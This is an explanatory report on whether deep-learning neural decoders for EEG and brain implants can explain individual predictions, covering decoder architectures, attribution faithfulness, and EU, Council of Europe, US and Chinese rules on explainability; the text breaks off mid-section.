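# Can deep-learning neural decoders explain their individual predictions well enough for regulators?

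## Neural decoders and the meaning of an explained prediction

A neural decoder is a program that turns recorded brain activity into an output such as a cursor movement, a word or a diagnosis. Decoders are central to brain–computer interfaces, which let a person operate a machine through brain signals. Researchers also train them for other tasks, such as sorting a night's recording into stages of sleep. Most of the strongest decoders are now deep neural networks, which compute their output through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers in those layers are set by training on examples rather than chosen by an engineer, so a decoder can be accurate even when its maker cannot tell a patient or regulator why it produced a particular output.

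In post-hoc explanation, someone runs a separate method on the finished network to try to supply that account. Whether such methods are good enough depends partly on what "explaining a prediction" means, and people in this field mean at least four different things by it.

### What decoders read, and what people use them for

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe it as portable, inexpensive and precise to the millisecond, but with a weak signal that muscle activity and outside interference easily obscure. Electrodes under the skull record a cleaner signal but require surgery. Some rest on the surface of the brain or on its outer membrane, while others penetrate the cortex and record individual neurons. Tu's (2026) review of implant safety also covers a type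 that sits inside a vein. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain. It needs a large scanner and measures these changes over seconds, so it suits research much better than everyday control.

People with paralysis use decoders to move a cursor or a robotic limb, or to speak. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement) who controlled computer applications with six speech commands, decoded from electrodes on the cortex. The decoder's median accuracy was about 91% over three months without retraining. EEG decoders stage sleep, detect seizures, support diagnosis and estimate states such as mental workload. Explanations matter more for labels such as "drowsy" or "no seizure", because nobody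 can see directly whether they are right, whereas a user sees at once when a cursor goes the wrong way.

The question has become practical because brain implants are entering medical use. On 13 March 2026 China's medical products regulator approved NEO, made by Neuracle of Shanghai. *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use*, in Scientific American, describes NEO as a coin-sized implant that controls a robotic glove for people with spinal cord injuries who still have some upper-arm function. The hospital that led the 32-patient trial reports that every patient's grasp improved, in Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). Surgeons there implanted the first prescribed device on 13 July, according to Fudan University's *World's First* (2026). The United States has been slower, and Neuralink's implant remains investigational. The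 company announced in November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared it to start a pivotal trial, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Home use is further along than the approvals suggest. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He communicated 183,060 sentences and rated 92% of them as at least mostly correct. He marked some 14,000 as wrong, and no engineer was there to investigate them.

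### One trial, from electrodes to a score

A trial is one stretch of recording that the decoder turns into one prediction. Schirrmeister, Springenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization*, write a trial as a matrix X with one row for each electrode and one column for each time step. The decoder is a function f that assigns X a label from a fixed list. It has two parts:

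f(X) = g(φ(X))

Here φ extracts features from the recording and g classifies them. In older decoders an engineer designs most of φ by hand, whereas in a deep network training sets φ and g together.

The steps are easy to follow in EEGNet, a small and widely used network. In *EEGNet*, Lawhern, Solon and colleagues (2016) tested it on a public data set in which nine people imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, the feet or the tongue. Each trial holds two seconds of signal from 22 electrodes at 128 samples per second, so it is a grid of 22 by 256, or 5,632 numbers.

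The larger version of the network first slides eight temporal filters along every channel, producing eight filtered copies of the recording. Each filter is a row of 32 weights covering a quarter of a second, and its output at any moment is a weighted sum of the signal around that moment. A filter whose weights rise and fall like a wave lets one rhythm through and suppresses others.

The network then applies two spatial filters to each copy. A spatial filter is a weighted sum across the 22 electrodes, so it combines them into one time series and can favour one part of the scalp. This suits the task because rhythms at 8–12 and 18–26 cycles per second weaken over the motor cortex on the side opposite the imagined hand. The network passes the resulting 16 time series through a nonlinear function, averages neighbouring samples, mixes the series with a further set of filters that span half a second,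 and averages again. It has now reduced the original 5,632 numbers to 128.

For each of the four movements the network then computes a weighted sum of those 128 numbers, giving a raw score z. The softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all four movements j

If the decoder gives "left hand" a score of 0.7 and the other three classes share the rest, it predicts "left hand". The score doesn't explain why the decoder chose that class. Schirrmeister and colleagues warn that networks of this type can produce false predictions with high confidence, so the score is not a dependable measure of certainty either.

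### Families of decoder

A linear decoder multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In EEG work, the features usually come from hand-designed processing. The standard example, filter bank common spatial patterns, splits the signal into frequency bands, applies spatial filters, measures the power of the filtered signals and feeds those values to a simple classifier.

Convolutional networks, such as EEGNet, are the most common deep design for EEG. They slide small filters over the recording and learn the filter weights during training. Their early accuracy advantage was slight. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured 84.0% for their deep networks and 82.1% for the hand-designed method.

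Recurrent networks process a recording in time order, carrying a running summary from each step to the next. Transformers weigh every segment of the recording against every other. Card and colleagues gave one man a linear decoder for cursor control and later replaced it with a recurrent one. They also replaced the recurrent network in his speech decoder with a transformer, which reached 99.2% word accuracy when he repeated sentences from a screen.

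Foundation models are large networks, now mostly transformers, that developers pretrain on many unlabelled recordings and then adapt to particular tasks. Širca and colleagues compared six of them with EEGNet on ten data sets. One learned almost none of the tasks. The other five averaged at most 0.707 in balanced accuracy (the hit rate averaged over classes), against 0.647 for EEGNet. This gain is modest given that the largest model has about 20,000 times as many parameters as EEGNet, and foundation models are far harder to trace.

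### Four things that pass for an explanation

*A log of the computation.* For the EEGNet trial above, an engineer could store the input, the weights and every intermediate number, and anyone could rerun the arithmetic and get the same four scores. Such a log is useful, but keeping one takes more care than it seems to. The speech implant's software keeps recalibrating the decoder in the background, so a log that omits the exact weights in use at the time would not reproduce a wrong sentence. Even a complete log can fail to help its reader understand the prediction. Rajpura, Cecotti and Meena (2023), in *Explainable artificial intelligence approaches for brain-computer interfaces*, give the example of saying that an output neuron fired because neurons in earlier layers were active. They observe that this is an explanation of a kind, but that most audiences could not understand it.

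Attribution methods give each input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Lawhern and colleagues used DeepLIFT, which compares the trial with a baseline, in this case a recording of all zeros. Positive numbers are evidence for the predicted class, and negative numbers are evidence against it. DeepLIFT gives one number for each channel and moment, which is awkward for a neurologist who thinks in terms of rhythms and brain regions. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) describes a way to convert these numbers into frequencies and estimated sources inside the brain. In the speech decoder of Card and colleagues, a network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds every 80 milliseconds, and a language model then picks likely words. A wrong word may therefore be partly due to the statistics of English, which a map of electrode contributions won't show.

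An attribution map may correctly show that electrodes near the eyes drove a prediction about hand movement, but it doesn't show why the network relies on them. Širca and colleagues found a case of this in two data sets of real and imagined movement. Most models lost more accuracy when the researchers blanked out electrodes that should carry no movement signal than when they blanked out the ones that should. The researchers attribute this to eye movements that contaminate the recordings. Eye movement is a confound here, a signal that goes with the right answer but isn't the brain activity of interest. To find out why a model learned to rely on such a signal, someone has to examine the training data and how researchers collected it, because the map of a single trial doesn't contain that information.

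Some explanations give people reasons they can contest. Imagine that an EEG monitor labels a train driver as drowsy and the employer acts on it. The driver can do nothing with an explanation made up of 5,632 numbers. But if the employer says that a certain rhythm at the back of the head stayed high for 40 seconds, and that company policy treats this as drowsiness, the driver can reply, perhaps without success, that closing one's eyes against the sun has the same effect. Such reasons include matters outside the network, such as a threshold that somebody chose. Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute similarly distinguishes knowing how and why a model behaved as it did from having a process that is open to inspection and that its owners can justify. A draft taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2021), also separates output sufficient to evaluate compliance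 from operations that people can easily understand, and both from output that supports a meaningful decision.

Nearly all the research on explaining decoders is about which inputs mattered, and it is written for other researchers. Rajpura and colleagues reviewed 84 studies and found that the most common reason for explaining a model was to check its features against known neurophysiology. They wrote in 2023 that the field had not yet explored causal explanations.

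### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation accounts for a model's general behaviour. An experiment by Lawhern and colleagues shows why a global explanation cannot replace a local one. Participants watched a rapid series of photographs and pressed a button whenever a person or vehicle appeared. A target photograph therefore set off both a brain response to the rare image, known as the P300, and motor activity from the button press. The researchers trained a version of EEGNet with four spatial filters to detect targets, then inspected the filters and deleted them in every combination. One filter appeared to track the P300, and another showed activity over the left motor cortex, as expected when right-handed people press a button.

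The intact model scored 0.905 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.875 without the P300 filter, 0.887 without the motor filter, and 0.833 without both. These drops are good global evidence that the model draws on both signals, but they do not show whether, on a given trial, it detected recognition of the target or only the movement of a finger. A regulator or patient asking about that trial needs a local explanation.

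### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between the faithfulness and the plausibility of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A neurologist reading a decoder's output is in much the same position as the judge.

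They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An expert who finds that a scalp map "makes sense" has shown only that it is plausible. Širca and colleagues present their own maps as a plausibility test and call a pass necessary but not sufficient evidence of trustworthy decoding. That seems a fair standard for a decoder, but it would be a bad one for an explanation. If a decoder relies on eye movements, a map that looked right would hide the fault, so a faithful map has to look wrong.

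Fluent prose makes the confusion more likely. *EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a language model to turn attribution results for EEG foundation models into a written report. The report may be much easier to read than the numbers, but it can't be more faithful to the decoder, and the rewriting can introduce new errors.

Even if an explanation helps users make better decisions, that does not show it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

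Researchers therefore fall back on indirect checks. In a deletion test, for example, they remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), notes that such checks rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. On that view, an attribution method might be faithful enough for a sleep-staging network but not for a seizure detector, or for clean recordings but not for those made with a loose electrode.

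## What laws and guidelines ask for

No single law requires neural decoders to be explainable. Several laws and guidelines have narrower provisions, which differ in what must be explained, who receives the explanation and whether anyone can enforce them. The broadest demand written specifically for neurotechnology comes from draft guidelines that would not be legally binding. The binding rules mostly require information about a system as a whole, and the few that cover individual decisions apply only under certain conditions.

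The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the longest of these texts and applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revised it in July 2026, largely to give companies more time. The Act divides responsibility between a provider, which places a system on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. The company that sells a seizure detector is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer.

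### Which decoders fall under the AI Act

Most decoders in the scientific literature fall outside the Act. It exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the revised text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It also exempts development work before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Someone who uses a system privately, such as a person with a speech implant at home, is not a deployer and has no duties.

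The Act's explanation duties apply almost entirely to "high-risk" systems. A decoder can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what people use it for.

The product route depends on Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the Medical Devices Regulation. A decoder that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Implants and most diagnostic software meet that condition.

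Annex III lists sensitive uses instead of products, including monitoring workers, evaluating students, deciding who receives public benefits, lie detection by the police and emotion recognition. The EEG monitor from the previous section, which labels a train driver as drowsy, probably belongs in Annex III if an employer buys it as a headband and uses it to monitor its drivers. If a manufacturer builds it into the train to prevent accidents, it may count as a safety component under railway law. Railway law is in Section B of Annex I, and hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to products in that section.

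Some systems fit both lists. A device that uses EEG to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first is both a medical device and a triage system under Annex III. In the 2026 revision, the European Parliament and Council settled that providers of such systems must pass the assessment in medical device law. They left these systems in Annex III, which matters to patients because the Act's right to an individual explanation covers only Annex III systems.

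### What providers must supply

Under Article 11, a provider must write technical documentation before it sells a high-risk system. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". That last phrase is part of the description of the design, so a global account of the model would probably satisfy it without attributions for individual predictions. The documentation must give public authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before sale, enough information to judge whether the system complies with the Act, but Article 11 does not require an account of any particular trial.

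The 2026 revision of the EU AI Act lets small companies use a simplified form for their documentation, which notified bodies must accept. It also extends this option to a new class of "small mid-caps", which Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. Many makers of neural decoders would qualify.

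A company that builds its product on somebody else's EEG foundation model has a harder job, because it has to document a network it did not train. Article 25 requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs. However, suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. An EEG foundation model handles only one kind of signal, so it probably isn't general-purpose in the Act's sense. In that case, the developers of an open-source one would not have to make such an agreement with a company that turns it into a seizure detector.

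Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, and providers and deployers must keep them for at least six months. The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the input that led to a match. A seizure detector's log might lawfully record that at 03:12 a given software version produced "no seizure" with a score of 0.8, but omit the recording itself, without which nobody could rerun or explain the prediction.

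Article 13 comes closer to the ordinary meaning of explainability. Providers must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could argue that this last requirement doesn't apply to a decoder without an explanation tool. A regulator could answer that the general duty still applies, and that a neurologist can't interpret a bare label. Much depends on what "interpret" means. Good instructions and a calibrated score are enough if it means knowing what a score of 0.8 stands for and how often such scores are wrong, but the provider needs a local explanation if it means knowing what in the recording produced the score.

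Under Article 14, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, resist trusting it too readily, override its output and "correctly interpret" that output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. This wording implies that such tools exist but does not require any particular one. If a hospital's overseer relies on a saliency map that has little to do with the network's computation, the overseer is misreading the output. A lawyer could argue from the word "correctly" that Article 14 rules out misleading explanations even where it does not require anyone to provide an explanation.

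Whether an output is interpretable also depends on who reads it. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the revised Article 4, they need only support the development of that literacy and don't have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. A separate rule still requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

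Regulators get access to materials more than explanations. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, can obtain a provider's documentation and data sets and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Bodies that enforce fundamental rights can now obtain documents "in accessible language" through those authorities. This power covers only documents created or maintained under the Act, so these bodies can't use it to get an explanation of a disputed prediction if nobody wrote one. If the documents are not enough, they can ask for technical tests of the system, which may well be more useful.

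### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 is the only part of the Act that gives an individual a right to an explanation of a decision. The person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that the AI system played in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Several conditions apply:

- The system must appear in Annex III, outside the entry on critical infrastructure.
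- The deployer must have taken a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose a railway suspends a driver after its EEG headband flags drowsiness. The driver can ask for an explanation, and the railway could reply that the headband flagged three episodes in one week and that company policy is to suspend drivers after two. This reply describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't explain why the decoder labelled any of those stretches of EEG as drowsy.

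The text supports the railway up to a point, because it requires an explanation of the deployer's decision rather than the decoder's prediction. But recital 171, one of the introductory passages that courts use to interpret the Act, states that the explanation should give people a basis on which to exercise their rights. A driver who thinks the headband misclassified closed eyes as sleepiness can hardly contest the suspension without knowing which features of the recording affected the prediction. On this stronger reading, the railway needs a local explanation of the prediction, which it will have to get from the provider because it cannot inspect the network itself. Courts considering this question can also look to the GDPR, discussed below, which contains a similar right that judges have already interpreted.

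Article 86 covers the headband at work but mostly leaves out the medical devices people depend on most. A diagnostic decoder that is high-risk only because it is a medical device is not listed in Annex III, so a patient whose seizure it missed cannot invoke the article. The article also would not help the man with ALS in the study by Card and colleagues, even if he lived in Europe, because no deployer makes a decision about him when his implant produces a wrong sentence.

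### Emotion, intention and brain signals

Emotion recognition has its own rules, and lawyers can disagree about whether they cover brain decoders. The definition, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, covers AI systems for identifying or inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from their biometric data. Both "biometric data" and "intentions" are hard to apply to brain decoders.

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing and relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. EEG fits this definition. Under the GDPR, biometric data must also allow or confirm someone's unique identification, and under recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. A headband maker could therefore argue that its recordings are not biometric because it never uses them to identify anyone. The Council of Europe's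 *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) give this argument some support by describing an overlap between neural data and biometric data "when uniquely identifying a person". The broader reading still seems better for the AI Act, because its legislators left the identification condition out of the definition. Requiring identification would also leave the Act's category of emotion recognition systems nearly empty, since software that infers anger from a face doesn't usually need to know whose face it is.

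A decoder that detects an attempt to move the left hand infers an intention in the everyday sense, so a literal reading of "intentions" in the definition would make every brain-controlled cursor an emotion recognition system. Recital 18 suggests a narrower reading, because its examples are all emotions, such as happiness, anger and shame. It also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The drowsiness headband is therefore probably not an emotion recognition system, but a headband that reports frustration probably is.

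The classification matters because the Act has, since February 2025, prohibited systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Explaining a prohibited system's predictions does not make it lawful. Elsewhere, an emotion decoder is a high-risk system under Annex III, so Article 86 covers decisions based on it. Article 50 also requires deployers to tell people that such a system is operating on them. Kowalski (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, notes that Article 50's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 and reports that the European Commission has published draft guidance on classifying high-risk systems.

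### Dates, missing standards and the future of medical devices

Articles 11 to 14 do not apply yet. The 2026 revision moved their starting date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those classed as high-risk under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

The standards matter because the Act's wording is so general. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A standard on transparency could turn "sufficiently transparent" into a requirement that assessors can check, for example by specifying how to test an explanation or by allowing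 well-documented accuracy in its place. Without one, each provider has to argue that its system is transparent enough, and each notified body has to judge that argument. The revision's list of competences for notified bodies is also of little help, because it has a category for AI systems that process "signal and audio data" but none for brain recordings.

Legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86, so the right it grants formally began on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the right covers Annex III systems, and the provision that makes those systems high-risk was also postponed, to 2 December 2027. It's hard to see how anyone could use the right before then.

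Older products may be exempt for much longer. The Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the revision's recitals, if at least one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. A headband model first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale without its wearers gaining any right under Article 86, as long as the maker does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

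This exception fits neural decoders poorly because their makers often change them. The switch to a transformer in Card and colleagues' speech decoder looks like a significant design change. The decoder's automatic recalibration probably doesn't count as one, although it can alter the predictions.

For medical devices, the larger uncertainty is whether Articles 11 to 14 will apply directly. Medical device law is in Section A of Annex I, so the Act's requirements apply alongside it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed, in COM(2025) 1023, to move it to Section B. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, and Articles 11 to 14 and 86 are not among them. Reed Smith point out that the July 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so their makers still have to comply by August 2028.

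When the legislators moved machinery, they required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028, so the duty of transparency should survive there. Moving medical devices would probably be less drastic than it sounds if the Commission had to do the same for them. Even without a move, the revision lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 where a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027, so a maker of seizure detectors can't yet know exactly which transparency duties it will have.

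### The GDPR and the ruling in C-203/22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the AI Act does not change it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits for health data, which include many brain recordings. Where an exception allows the decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

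For years lawyers disputed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found her unlikely to pay. She wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

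The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the computation meets that standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

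A log of the computation, the simplest of the four kinds of explanation in the previous section, does not satisfy this ruling because it isn't intelligible. The words "actually applied" exclude an explanation that is merely plausible, which brings the ruling closer than any of the other texts to requiring faithfulness. The Court's suggestion about changed data describes a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. For a credit score this could be a sentence about income, but for the headband it would have to concern a recognisable feature of the EEG, such as the strength of a rhythm, rather than single voltages.

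The GDPR right applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a neurologist who reads the EEG and then makes the diagnosis takes the case outside Article 22. Having a person sign off at the end is not always enough, though. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it when deciding. If the railway suspends every driver whom the headband flags, the flag may well count as an automated decision, and the driver could use the GDPR without waiting for Article 86. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the two will overlap less than they seem to. It adds most where a person makes a real decision with the system's help.

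### The Council of Europe's draft

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. One of its committees is writing guidelines on how its data protection convention (Convention 108) and the modernised version (Convention 108+) apply to brain data. The draft of 11 February 2026 contains the most direct demand in any of these texts, which is that developers who combine neural data processing with AI should make those systems explainable. The people affected, auditors and regulators should be able to understand "how decisions are made" and hold somebody to account for the results.

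This sentence goes further than the AI Act because it has no high-risk threshold, makes no exception for medical devices and applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It also requires one system to be understandable to three very different audiences. An auditor may be able to use a table of attributions, but a patient can't. The draft's opening definitions cover terms such as "neural data" and "mental privacy" but not "explainable", and "how decisions are made" could refer to the model in general or to each decision. The mention of accountability for "any outcomes" favours the second reading, since it is difficult to hold anyone accountable for an outcome nobody can explain.

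Elsewhere in the draft, the Council of Europe committee recommends explainable AI as one accountability measure. It also asks regulators to examine what companies infer from brain data as well as the data themselves. It lists emotion recognition, the decoding of images or meaning, and predictions of psychiatric illness or future behaviour as higher-risk inferences.

In February, many passages of the draft still had alternatives in square brackets, although the sentence on explainability did not. The committee discussed the draft again in June and asked its secretariat for a new version, with written comments due by 2 July. It planned to finalise and adopt the guidelines at its plenary meeting of 18–20 November 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2026), the short official record of the June meeting. The February wording is evidence of what the drafters wanted, but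 any adopted version may differ.

Such guidelines interpret a convention and create no separate duties for companies. Convention 108+ itself would bind the states that ratify it, but it needs 38 ratifications to enter into force and had 34 by June 2026. Its Article 9 gives people the right to know the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them, even if the decision is not fully automated. If the convention enters into force, the draft's sentence on explainability could influence how authorities interpret that right for brain data.

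### UNESCO, the United States and China

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* describes its main concerns as mental privacy, fair access to treatment, and misuse in commerce and employment. The Recommendation urges governments to pass their own laws and calls for clearer oversight and evidence-based evaluation. It does not bind companies, so it would affect decoder makers only through national rules.

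Under US federal law, software that supports a clinician's decisions can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a signal or pattern from a signal acquisition system, such as an EEG machine. An EEG decoder for diagnosis is therefore a medical device no matter how well its maker can explain it.

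The FDA mostly makes recommendations for such devices. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, it asks manufacturers to describe the model, the data behind it and its performance, and to give users the information they need to use the device safely. The transparency principles it published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 call for information on a device's logic "when available". The FDA emphasizes evidence that the device works, and a manufacturer could follow this advice without explaining any individual output.

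Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law creates a binding right similar to the European ones. A person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The Chinese device regulator's 2022 guideline on reviewing AI products is more relevant to medical devices such as the NEO implant. It recommends that developers relate black-box algorithms to existing medical knowledge to make them more explainable. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a request for plausibility. A developer could meet it by showing that a decoder's saliency maps highlight the motor cortex, whether or not the maps reflect what the network computed.

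### The demands in order of strength

The table ranks the demands by how much they require someone to reveal about a single prediction, not by their legal force. The most ambitious demand is not legally binding, and the GDPR, which is binding and already in force, applies only to a narrow set of decisions. Judging whether post-hoc tools can satisfy any of these demands requires evidence about the tools.

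| What someone must provide | To whom, and when | Source and legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that an emotion recognition system is in use | People exposed to it, during use | AI Act, Article 50: binding since 2 August 2026 |
| A description of the system's logic, design and accuracy | Authorities and assessors, before sale | AI Act, Article 11: binding from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I). FDA draft guidance: not binding |
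| Logs of events during operation | Providers and deployers, and authorities on request | AI Act, Article 12: same dates |
| Output that users can interpret correctly and override | Deployers and the people who oversee the system, throughout use | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14: same dates |
| The system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The affected person, on request | AI Act, Article 86: binding for Annex III systems only, in practice from December 2027 |
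| The procedure and principles actually applied to a person's data to reach a result | The person concerned, on request | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h), as interpreted in C-203/22: binding now, mainly for fully automated decisions |
| A system whose decisions individuals, auditors and regulators can all understand | All three groups, with no stated trigger or deadline | Council of Europe draft guidelines: not binding |

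## Why a large decoder is hard to trace, and what a simpler one costs

People can read the arithmetic behind a linear decoder's prediction directly from the decoder, without post-hoc tools. They can't do this with a deep network for several reasons, and size is not the main one.

### Reading a prediction off a linear decoder

A linear decoder's score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant b:

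z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A simple drowsiness detector might have two inputs, the strength of a slow rhythm at the back of the head and the rate of blinking, both relative to the driver's normal level. The weights are 2 and 0.5, b is −3, and the device flags drowsiness when z is above zero. If the rhythm is at 1.8 times its normal strength and blinking is normal, the rhythm contributes 3.6 and blinking 0.5, so z = −3 + 3.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the device flags the driver. Anyone can also calculate that the device would not have flagged the driver if the rhythm had been below 1.25 times its normal strength, which is the kind of statement the EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

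Each input's contribution to a linear decoder's score can be calculated exactly and does not depend on the values of the other inputs. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the score. However, they describe the decoder rather than the brain, since a linear decoder can give a large weight to an electrode that carries only noise if this cancels the same noise in other electrodes.

### Where the sum breaks down

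Deep networks pass their weighted sums through nonlinear functions between layers. One common function, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a single unit with two inputs:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 makes the output 0, so each input seems responsible for all of the output, and the two contributions add up to twice the output. One could give each input half the credit, but that split is a convention somebody has to choose.

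Inputs can also substitute for one another. When Lawhern and colleagues deleted both the P300 filter and the motor filter from EEGNet, performance fell by 0.072, compared with a total of 0.048 when each was deleted separately. A researcher who deleted one filter at a time would have underestimated how much performance depended on the pair.

EEGNet is still fairly easy to trace. Its temporal and spatial filters come before its first nonlinear function, so an engineer could write each of the 16 time series they produce as a weighted sum of voltages. After that function, the effect of one voltage depends on the rest of the trial.

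Networks also spread information over many units, rather than reserving one for a brain rhythm and another for eye movement. The most prominent activity inside a network may have little to do with its output. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* (Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues, 2025) analysed an artificial network of 1,200 spiking neurons that reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle. The network's output was a weighted sum of the neurons' spikes, yet the combination of neurons that set the output accounted for only about 2% of the variance in the network's activity.

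Foundation models add attention. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-FM-Compass*, reviewed 55 of these models and found that about 84% use transformers. Such a model typically cuts the recording into short patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. An attention layer then builds a new version of each token from a weighted average over the others:

new token i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with the sum running over all tokens j

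Here vⱼ is a transformed copy of token j, and aᵢⱼ is its weight. The formula resembles a linear decoder's, except that the model computes the weights from the recording, so changing one patch can alter the weights on all the others. Ten seconds from 22 electrodes, cut into one-second patches for each channel, would give 220 tokens. If each token can draw on all 220, that makes 48,400 weights, and a transformer computes several such sets in each layer. After the first layer, the token that began as the seventh second at one electrode already contains a mixture of the whole recording. Ma and Wang conclude that people cannot directly interpret how particular channels and time segments contribute to such a model's prediction.

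A prediction may also depend on data from before the trial. Recurrent networks can carry information over from earlier stretches of recording, and so can the steps that prepare the signal. One method that Liu and colleagues describe normalises each sample with the help of a running average:

mₜ = α mₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) xₜ

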